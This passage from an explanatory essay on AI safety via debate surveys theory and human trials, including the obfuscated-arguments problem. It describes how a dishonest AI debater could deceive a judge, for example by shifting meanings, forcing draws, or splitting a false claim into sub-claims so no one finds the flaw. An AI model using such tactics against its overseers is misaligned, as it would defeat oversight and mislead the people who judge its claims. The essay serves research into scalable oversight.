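- B: The passport won't arrive in time. (This attacks A.)
- C: The expedited service takes only two weeks. (This attacks B.)
- D: The traveller has a second passport that is still valid. (This also attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C or D, so the judge accepts both. They attack B, so the judge rejects it. B was the only argument that attacked A, so the judge accepts A, and Bali wins.

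Now suppose Alice, who is arguing for Alaska, has the last word. She adds E, that the expedited service is closed this month, which attacks C. The judge accepts E and rejects C, but Bali still wins because D, Bob's other, independent answer to her point about the passport, still defeats B. Alice loses even though her last reply was good and nobody answered it. Without D, it would have won her the debate.

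For a case with no verdict, drop E and replace D:

- A: Go to Bali, because it is warm.
- B: The passport won't arrive in time. (This attacks A.)
- C: The expedited service takes only two weeks. (This attacks B and D.)
- D: The expedited service takes six weeks. (This attacks C.)

Every argument now has an attacker, so the judge has no unattacked argument to start from and accepts none. The question about Bali stays undecided. The judge could consistently accept A and C, or B and D, but the framework gives no reason to prefer either pair. Repeating C and D would not help, because the judge needs information from outside the circle, such as a reliable record of how long the service takes.

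An endless chain, in which each argument attacks the one before it, has the same result. If the judge cuts the chain off, the opening claim survives after an even number of replies and fails after an odd number so, again, the side with the last word wins.

Dung proved that if no sequence of attacks goes on forever, the judge can accept or reject every argument in exactly one way. This condition also rules out arguments that attack each other in a circle, since one can go round a circle forever.

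Together, this theorem and Demski's assumption help explain why chains need to end. Suppose honest arguments never attack each other and every dishonest argument has an honest defeater. The honest arguments then form what Dung called a stable extension, a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. If every chain ends, this is the only stable extension, so the cautious judge accepts all the honest arguments and no others. But if honest and dishonest replies alternate forever, the dishonest ones also form a stable extension, and the judge cannot tell which set is honest.

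The theory takes the list of attacks as given, but a real judge has to draw it up. A judge who is fooled by a false reply will add it to the list, and will accept a false statement if nobody attacks it. Honest arguments can also attack each other, since genuine evidence sometimes counts against a true claim.

### What if false replies are only harder to find?

Demski thought there may well be some string of words that would talk a judge out of any given belief, and he had no strong reason to think people are harder to fool. He therefore did not want to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing false reply. He fell back on the assumption that convincing false replies exist but are much harder to find than honest ones. For debaters of limited ability, q could then be high and r low, even though a perfect debater would find every false reply.

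This shifts the argument from perfect players to training. A system that is mostly honest and lies badly will lose points for lying. To profit from dishonesty, it might have to learn to lie well in a single step of training. Demski admitted that it would be hard to be confident in assumptions like these, and that spelling them out had somewhat lowered his trust in debate. He also agreed with Shah that for sufficiently smart players, nothing distinguishes an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The fallback therefore offers the least protection against the smartest systems, which are the ones people worry about most.

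Some mathematical work supports the idea that one side can win by having more good replies, even if neither side ever runs out. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician does not know who has the 32. Each economist submits four examples for the politician to check, and loses immediately if any are false. Both can find four real examples, so the politician can't tell who has the 32 just from the fact that they did.

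The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The preference has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits.

Heckett and Conitzer work out a version in which the politician draws up a random list of favoured sets of four examples for each economist. About one possible set in 222 is on the list. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, so about 162 will be favoured. The economist with 8 can form only 70, and usually none is favoured. If both submit favoured sets, the politician looks up the winner in a table filled in at random beforehand. The economist with more examples can nearly always find a set that beats anything the other could submit, so the politician picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

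That figure assumes each economist knows which examples the other has. If they don't, the politician can rank all the sets at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with 8 examples then wins about 0.2% of the time, because they hold only 70 of the 36,030 available sets. But good rules are not always this easy to design. Heckett and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a given game has a perfect rule is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

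The bigger difficulty in applying this to debate is that the politician can check every example, whereas the false replies that worried Demski fool the judge. The rule also picks the side with more arguments, which is the right side only if there are more arguments for the truth. A commenter on Demski's post suspected that there may be fewer truths than lies, which would give a liar more to choose from. If enough of those lies fooled the judge, the rule would pick the liar just as reliably.

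## Which rules stop a debater from arguing for ever?

A limit on the number of statements will end any debate, but the verdict may then depend on who spoke last. The design by Irving and colleagues also narrows the debate as it goes on. The debaters follow one line of argument down to a claim small enough for the judge to check, and the ruling on that claim alone decides the whole debate.

Most long arguments are long because they cover many separate points, and the debaters take up only one at each stage. Each debater wants to dispute the point on which the other is most clearly wrong. Even an argument that looks like a single long chain can be shortened by having one debater state what the first half establishes and the other choose which half to dispute.

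### A disputed sum

Suppose a company made 1,048,576 payments last year, totalling exactly £50,000,000. Alice, the dishonest debater, says they total £50,000,100. The judge can add two numbers and look up a single payment, but has no time to add up a million payments.

The rules require Alice to state a total for each half of the list. If her two figures don't add up to £50,000,100, the judge notices and she loses at once. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, because the true figures, £24,900,000 and £25,100,000, add up to £50,000,000. Bob, who knows the true figures, picks a half that she has got wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

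After one halving, 524,288 payments are still in dispute. After ten there are 1,024, and after 20 there is one. By then Alice may be claiming that a £40 payment was £140. The judge looks it up and Bob wins. The judge has done 20 additions and looked up one payment, whereas checking the total unaided would have taken more than a million additions.

If Alice had given the correct total, she could also have given correct figures at every later step. Bob could have challenged any half, and the single payment left at the end would have matched her figure.

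The dishonest Alice can reply to every challenge in this debate, but each reply commits her to the same error in a smaller part of the list. She loses because the judge can check the last claim without trusting either debater.

The list can be too long for anyone to write down. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers up to 2ⁿ. If n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ numbers, far too many to test one by one. But 100 halvings reduce the dispute to a single number, and a computer can quickly test whether that number is prime.

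### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a debate of this kind can settle a very large class of problems. In the proof, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check things quickly but can't search through an enormous number of possibilities.

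Even a single helper lets this judge find out more than it could alone. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if a helper names the 300 people, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs. The class NP consists of problems whose solutions a judge can check this quickly.

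Adding an opponent lets the judge decide more questions. If Alice says that no such group exists, she has no obvious short proof, but Bob can refute her by naming one. If Bob would certainly find any group that existed and he doesn't name one, the judge can conclude that there isn't one. Some questions need a reply to Bob's reply, and so on. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

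PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A computer could try every possible game in turn, reusing the same memory. It would need little more memory than a single game takes up, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

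The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

H is the judge, x₀ is Alice's opening statement, x₁ is Bob's reply, and so on. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula means that Alice has an opening statement after which, whatever Bob replies at each turn, she can respond so that the judge says yes at the end. If this is false, Bob can always stop her. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic idea to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981, long before anybody applied it to AI safety.

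*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why the result holds, using the same argument as for the disputed sum. A computer whose entire state, including its memory, fits in 100 bits has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself for ever, so if it stops at all, it stops within 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Alice gives the computer's final state and its state halfway through the run. If the final state is wrong, either the first half doesn't lead to her halfway state or the second half doesn't lead from there to her final state. Bob picks the half with the error, Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. Even if the computer ran for 10³⁰ steps, 100 halvings narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge checks. Each statement in the debate describes only one or two 100-bit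 states.

Debate of this form can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup* that a computer could work out who wins by searching through every possible debate, and the memory this takes depends on the length of one transcript.

Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If they are right, the judge can learn things from the debate that it could never have worked out alone. But nobody has proved this. NP lies inside PSPACE, and even P versus NP is still open. Irving and colleagues also describe the theorem as an analogy, since they don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

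### What the theorem takes for granted

The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power. This is unrealistic, but it means the theorem holds even when a debater has an answer to everything. "For every x₁" covers every reply Bob could make, including the cleverest and most misleading ones, so the liar loses even after considering them all.

The liar loses only if the opponent is equally strong. In the disputed sum, Bob has to know which half is wrong. If Alice has put the whole error in one payment and Bob guesses at each halving, he will reach that payment about once in a million debates. In all the others, Alice's last figure will be correct and she will win. Two copies of one system are equally strong, but both can be too weak to find an error.

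The judge also has to be right about the last claim, because it alone decides the debate and a mistake there reverses the verdict. Looking up a payment is easy, but the last claim in a dispute about advanced mathematics may be full of words the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues give an example in which the debaters agree that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the first functor is therefore unique. A judge might see that the conclusion follows without knowing what a functor is, but only experiments can show whether people can do this reliably.

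A judge may also lose track of a long debate. In theory, a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time can still judge a debate of 100 statements, but Irving and colleagues thought that people judging in this way might make more mistakes.

Finally, the question has to break into parts (decomposition) so that a wrong answer always contains a wrong part, as in a sum, where a wrong total means that one of the half-totals is wrong. Irving and colleagues were less sure about questions that require weighing several kinds of evidence. One debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but the whole summary may be misleading even if the judge finds nothing wrong with the challenged part.

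Chance causes a different problem. Suppose the debaters are simulating a process in which a fair coin decides what happens at each step, and Alice says that it came up heads a thousand times in a row. That is extremely unlikely, but any single flip could have been heads, so the debate can end on any flip without exposing her. Fixing the coin flips in advance, as part of the question, would make the theorem hold again. Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes have large effects. Li and colleagues' newer protocol requires that the main claim can be broken into parts in such a way that a few errors among them don't overturn it.

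Some questions will still need more statements than the limit allows. Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that such a question is too hard to settle. In a dispute about a board game with a limit of 100 moves, for example, Alice can say that the game can't be decided that quickly. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to last longer. If Bob succeeds, Alice was wrong. Otherwise the judge accepts that the limit was too short. This is better than a confident wrong answer, but debate would be useless if a debater could always win by claiming that the question was too hard.

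### What went wrong when people tried it

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the AI systems. The debaters knew physics and argued about short but confusing problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, they had to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted the judges, who didn't know the answers, to pick the honest debater more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

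At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, and even clever, well-motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate often reached the wrong verdict. The honest debater was supposed to lead the judge to the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater kept finding ways to prevent this.

In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for a definition and added a new question. When both sides accuse each other of dodging, a judge who doesn't understand the physics can't tell whose question matters. Barnes told Filan on his podcast AXRP that better reading comprehension wouldn't solve this, because the judge lacks facts that only the debaters know.

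The researchers responded with structured rounds. Each debater supports an answer with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then lists objections to the opponent's claims. The opponent can either challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of the opponent's argument. The next round is about only one challenged objection, so a debater can no longer escape by changing the subject. The number of rounds is limited, so the debate must end, and the winner of the last round wins the debate.

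In their worked example, the debaters disagree about how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. The next round is about the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). The last round is about the claim that two of those lie between 5 and 10. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 does, and the judge can see that without knowing how many primes there are up to 20.

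The dishonest debater might insist that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, which makes the claim true, since 5 and 7 are both prime. To reach a total of five, the debater also needs the three primes up to 5, which are 2, 3 and 5. Both claims are then true, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. An honest debater who could only attack individual claims would have no false one to attack.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a fix for misleading arguments of this kind. Every round includes an extra question about whether the claims in it really support the answer, and the honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round. The rules also changed so that the judge decides which of two answers to a question is better, rather than whether a claim is true. This is because it isn't clear, for example, whether "The King of France is bald" is false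 or just meaningless when France has no king.

### Questioning a saved copy

A debater who can wait to choose what "between" means can defend whichever claim comes under attack. This was a serious problem in the physics debates, where the ambiguity was much harder to spot. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

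The argument fails whether "the iceberg" means the ice and air together or only the ice. In the first case, its displacement doesn't change. In the second, its displacement increases, but this doesn't imply that any water spills over. But the dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings, claiming to have meant only the ice if the honest debater disputed the increase, and the ice and air together if the honest debater disputed the spilling. Explaining this trick to the judge in 250 characters was difficult and often didn't work.

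An AI system can't change its meaning so easily, because researchers can save a copy of it at the moment it makes a statement. Later, an honest opponent can ask this copy several times what the statement meant and quote one of the answers to the judge. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose its answer to protect the part of the argument now under attack. If it always answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks the claim about spilling. If it always includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

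The researchers called this cross-examination. In theory, it expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and probably much more. NEXP problems can have solutions so long that writing one down takes exponential time. In the halving argument, Alice had to give the computer's complete state, which works only if the state is short enough for the judge to read. When it is too long, she can describe it vaguely and decide what she meant after Bob has picked a half. If Bob can question a saved copy of Alice about any single bit, she is in effect committed to every state from the beginning. This proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

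Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human trials needed a substitute. One was to let a debater who got an unexpected answer restart the debate from the earlier round. But a losing debater could keep restarting it forever, so the researchers had to rely on the debaters to act in good faith.

Another idea was to have debaters work in teams of two. When one debater answered a question, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer it too. A team that suspected its opponents of changing their story could challenge them. One of its members would then see both answers and try to guess which came from the teammate, and a correct guess would win the debate. A commenter noticed that a team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge whether or not anybody had cheated, because a blind guess is right half the time. The researchers hadn't yet tested this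 version.

Cross-examination may also make AI systems harder to train. A dishonest debater does best if its answers are unpredictable to its opponent but match those of its own saved copies. But the opponent is a copy of the same system, so it can predict whatever the saved copies can. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle.

### Charging debaters to continue

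Structured rounds need some way to decide which claim comes next. If the rules pick one of the debaters at random to choose, the dishonest debater can raise the same question every time its turn comes up, and the debate may go in circles without reaching anything the judge can settle. A debater with a losing case would prefer that to losing. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because nobody can use a method that always ends in a draw.

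Under the 2020 rules, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater gives up that part of its score and decides. If both would, one of them is chosen at random.

Suppose that Bob gets 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each choice he makes. In the disputed sum, he might make all 20 choices, losing 40 points, and still finish 60 ahead because he finds the wrong payment. If Alice's total had been correct, a dishonest Bob could have made just as many choices without finding an error, and would have lost 40 points. The deduction therefore discourages debaters from prolonging a debate without a good reason, but it has to be small compared with the prize. At 5 points a choice, the honest Bob would gain nothing by exposing a lie 20 levels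 down, and at 6 points he would do better to let Alice win.

This deals with a debater who never stops more directly than a fixed limit does, because it gives the debater a reason to stop. But it works only if honest debaters can tell whether continuing will benefit them. An honest debater who knows that there is an error, but not where it is, may pay to look for it and not find it.

Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring for claims that are only probably true. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore adopted a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. With logarithmic scoring, the dishonest debater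 gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. That is an average loss of about 0.09 points, so training no longer rewards overconfidence.

Another change deals with claims that depend on each other. The honest debater may know that two of the opponent's claims, A and B, can't both be true, but not which one is false. If the debater gave each a 50% chance and the judge treated them as unrelated, there would seem to be a 25% chance that both are true. Under the 2020 rules, the honest debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true.

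None of these changes helps when the dishonest debater's argument is so long that neither side can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano said they had no solution to this problem.

### How little the judge has to read

In the 2019 trials, judges were supposed to concentrate on the last round, but they sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the fewest bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must in theory inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

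In their method, Alice writes out every step of her calculation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For the disputed sum, Alice would write out all 1,048,575 additions. Bob needs only 20 bits to point to one of them, because 20 bits can distinguish 1,048,576 places. The judge then checks that addition and doesn't need to read the rest.

For a calculation of s elementary logical steps, the judge has to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Finding the step to check takes log₂ s bits, and checking it takes three more, two for its inputs and one for its output.

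Harder problems need a real debate first. Alice and Bob hold it as usual, but the judge doesn't read it. Alice then writes out the calculation by which the judge would have reached a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in that. The judge checks one step of Alice's account of the judge's own reasoning. In this way, the researchers showed that whenever debate can decide a problem efficiently, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (More exactly, they proved this for a slightly larger class than PSPACE, in which the judge also gets some fixed advice for each length of question.)

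Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 inspections, however complex the problem is, but that is the minimum for a question in which every bit can matter. The guaranteed maximum depends on the calculation, and for one with a trillion steps it is about 43. That is still very little to inspect, since 43 bits is less than six typed characters.

But nobody could judge an argument about icebergs from six characters. The method relies on Alice, Bob and the judge all knowing exactly how the judge reaches a verdict, down to the last logical step. Nobody has such a description for a human judge, and the researchers left open what happens when the judge is a large language model. The method also reduces only the judge's work. Alice may have to write out a trillion steps, and Bob then has to find the one that is wrong. The researchers also left open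 whether such short inspections would still be enough if Bob had limited computing power.

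## What if a false argument is too long for anyone to find the flaw?

A liar does not have to keep talking for ever. One long argument is enough if the honest debater can't find what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in December 2020, and it is probably the most serious technical version of the worry that a system could counter everything. An obfuscated argument meets four conditions:

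- Both debaters know that its conclusion is false.
- Only a few of its steps are wrong, but they are enough to make the whole argument fail.
- It is too long for anybody to find those steps by searching.
- Neither debater knows where they are.

The last condition is unusual, because people who hide a flaw normally know where they put it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He slipped in a few phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. Debate should catch a drafter like Moses, because an equally skilled opponent would know the same tricks. A dishonest debater can therefore beat a copy of itself only if its argument contains a flaw that it couldn't find either.

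### Two claims about a very large number

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes that nobody has found. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that the number has factors other than 1 and itself, and can prove this without finding one. For example, if N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. Similar tests work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

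The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so in a slightly tidied version of the example the debater picks some X below the square root and claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. But exactly one is false, and the dishonest debater chooses X so that each seems equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater knows that one is false but not which. Reliably picking the false claim is as hard as factoring the number, because a debater who could always do it could find the factor by halving the range about 1,024 times.

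So the honest debater has to guess which range to dispute, as Bob would if he didn't know the half-totals in the disputed sum, and will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor.

### A recipe for hiding a mistake from yourself

Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method for defending a false claim, F. The liar picks another claim, A, that has about an even chance of being true and that neither debater can check. The liar then asserts first that A is true, and second that if A is true, F is true. One of these assertions must be false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

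The liar can split either assertion again. To defend any claim P, the liar picks a new even-chance claim, Q, and says:

- If Q, then P.
- If the line above is true, then P.

P follows from these two lines, so the judge cannot object to the inference. If P is true, both lines are true. If P is false, exactly one line is false, and which one depends on Q. The number of claims doubles with each round, but if P is false, still only one of them is false. There are four claims after two rounds, each with a 25% chance of being the false one, and 16,384 claims after 14 rounds.

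The argument looks bizarre when written like this, but in ordinary language the liar would choose sub-claims that an honest debater might make. Each sub-claim would probably be true if the liar's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has assumed enough false claims to support almost anything.

A liar can hide a numerical error by spreading it out. Barnes and colleagues consider a count that the debaters can do exactly for short sections of a list but can only estimate for long ones. Suppose the liar overstates the total by 100 and divides the excess evenly between the two halves each time the list is split. After seven halvings, the excess in the disputed section is less than one on average, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary error in the estimate. By the time the section is short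 enough to count, the liar's figure for it is probably correct.

### What the judge sees

Suppose a false argument has 10,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check 20. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, the opponent can only guess which steps to check. The chance of finding the mistake is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. For an even chance, the judge would have to check 5,000 steps.

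Now suppose the honest debater has a correct argument of 10,000 steps, and the dishonest one says it has a mistake somewhere. All 20 checks will succeed, but they would also all succeed 99.8% of the time if the argument had one wrong step. A judge who began undecided between these two possibilities should be about 50.05% confident in the argument after the checks.

Whether a long argument is sound or false, the opponent can insist that it contains a flaw without being able to point to it. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, dishonest debaters will win by obfuscation, making false arguments so long that nobody can find the flaw. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims it has a hidden flaw, honest debaters will lose whenever they need a long argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way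 for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

### The physics questions

The OpenAI researchers ran into this problem in their 2019 trials, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that at a given height the pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

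A judge might still prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. But the judge would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. That comparison probably wouldn't work in a field the judge doesn't understand.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each was a tree of claims, and there seemed to be no easier way to find the mistake than checking every claim.

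The honest arguments were not much simpler. Two of them already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the physics.

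This evidence is suggestive, but it isn't an experimental result. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown that people can write such arguments. They had written a number of them, looked them over, and concluded that someone could get good at it with practice, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) infer from the same trials that training is likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. That may be true, but a few arguments written by people are weak evidence for it. AI systems, however, may be better than people at writing them.

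Experts can miss a flaw in their own reasoning. An early version of the same paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined one of its central terms. Three researchers who were not among the original authors later found the error and fixed it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The theorem of Irving and colleagues avoids the problem because its debaters have unlimited computing power and could factor RSA-2048. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that even superhuman AI will fall far short of such debaters. According to a widely held but unproved thesis, a standard model of computation, ordinary or quantum, can imitate any physical computer without an enormous slowdown. If so, even a superhuman system probably can't solve the worst cases of the hardest NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE.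 When an AI system seems to solve such cases, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the particular cases that nature produces. The honest debater may therefore have a winning strategy but be unable to find it.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's own clever ways of representing a problem would let it find the flaw in an argument far too large to write out. They now think this was too optimistic, and that debate between bounded debaters can establish only claims in the complexity class MA.

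MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin writes a proof, and Arthur, who doesn't trust him, checks it using coin flips, with a small chance of error. The proof's length and the checking time must both be polynomial in the length of the question. For a question 100 bits long, the proof might be 10,000 or a million symbols. A proof for a problem in NEXP, which debate with cross-examination could in theory settle, might need 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, or about 10³⁰.

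We can trust debate between bounded debaters only when someone could have written out the whole argument and checked it. But then the debate is hardly necessary, because both sides could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

Debate can greatly shorten the explanation a person needs, because a model's own reasoning may be much shorter than any version a person could follow. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, Alice can write her 1,000 steps, Bob can pick one, and Alice can explain only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this advantage disappears if Alice fills her 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can verify. Bob doesn't know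 which one to pick, so he has to ask for all of the explanations.

Some knowledge may never have come from a step-by-step argument. A physicist can be rightly 90% sure of an answer from long experience, yet unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check. A model may likewise rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that such a model could, in principle, state how well the rule worked on each half of its training data and let the other debater challenge either claim. But neither debater would remember the data well enough to choose which half to dispute.

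Later theory has not solved this problem. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still called debaters' limited computation a serious obstacle, because finding the flawed sub-claim can take far more computation than writing the sub-claims did.

### Would a liar often get the chance?

Factoring suits a dishonest debater unusually well, and Barnes and Christiano did not think their RSA example would defeat a real debate. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so the judge could check all of it.

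One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* hoped that obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances, which people could learn to recognise. A dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. That is easy when arguing about prime factors, but it may be hard with most subjects, where a false claim tends to contradict something else soon.

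The reply was that weaker versions of the problem are common. If someone asks for the best available flight, a debater can offer the best one it has found so far, knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. The judge can give the opponent more time and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't help with factoring, because a debater who has searched for a year without finding a factor has almost no progress to show. It is still unclear whether most hard questions are more like finding flights or more like factoring. The physics examples suggest that the problem isn't confined to cryptography, though they may be weak evidence.

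### Should the judge distrust long arguments?

A judge who treated length as a warning sign would also punish honest debaters, whose arguments in the physics trials were long too. A better test is whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. In the RSA example, the honest debater can explain that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so the other side's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none.

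In other subjects, the honest debater may have only a feeling that an argument is needlessly messy. Barnes said that she could sometimes recognize such an argument in mechanics, where an argument about energy is often simpler than one about forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge who knows less than the debaters is usually in that position. The debaters could hold a second debate about whether the first argument is suspicious, but the honest debater would still have to justify that feeling to the judge.

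*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing the liar, Alice, instead. Bob chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. He asks whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob reveals the factor and wins. If the copy says it can't tell, Alice's certainty about RSA-2048 is unjustified. Bob's question is called a trapdoor instance because he knows the answer to a problem that is too hard for anyone else to solve.

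Bob can't always make a puzzle that he already knows the answer to. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into an output that looks random. One kind of puzzle gives an output and asks for an input that produces it. If Bob can choose the output, he can pick an input, compute its output, and use that as the puzzle. But he can't produce even one solved example if the rules fix the output in advance.

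The copy must also be unable to tell test questions from real ones, or it could answer honestly in the test while Alice goes on lying in the debate. Another commenter pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know" every time. To count that against Alice, the judge would need a guarantee that Bob's questions are about as hard as the ones in the debate. According to the reply, nobody knew how to state such a guarantee in a useful form.

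### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Barnes and Christiano did allow that a judge can trust some long arguments. If an argument can fail only when many of its steps are wrong, then when it does fail, random checks will soon find a wrong step.

Li and colleagues give an example of how the claimed margin affects the chance of catching a false argument. Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support her, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing which ones she misdescribed, Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a 26% chance of catching her. If he checks ten, his chance is about 96%.

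But suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her. If she has misdescribed just one of them, the majority is against her, and checking one of the 50 at random has only a 2% chance of finding the error. One false step also defeats an argument in which every step must be true, and the longer the argument, the harder that step is to find. If there are 10,000 steps and one is false, each random check has a 0.01% chance of finding it.

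Even robust arguments take much more work to check when they rest on further arguments. Suppose the claim about each paper depends on another vote with a two-thirds majority, and so on for five levels. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he will follow the error to the bottom about once in 1,024 debates. That is much less work than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but it still means holding about a thousand debates over one answer. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge as a black box, meaning that it can use the judge's verdicts but not any knowledge of how the judge reaches them.

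New protocols are designed so that fragile arguments lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some correct arguments are fragile too and will lose along with the false ones. How serious this problem is depends on how many important questions have a robust argument available. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short enough or robust enough to check in this way.

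## Can the rules be changed so that long false arguments lose?

The rules can be changed so that long false arguments lose, but some true claims then lose too. Debate rules are complete if a debater defending a true claim can win, and sound if an opponent can beat a debater defending a false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a judge could reject every argument that is too long to read. It is harder to accept as many correct arguments as possible without accepting false ones that look like them. Researchers have proposed three main ways to do this since 2023.

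### Writing out every step

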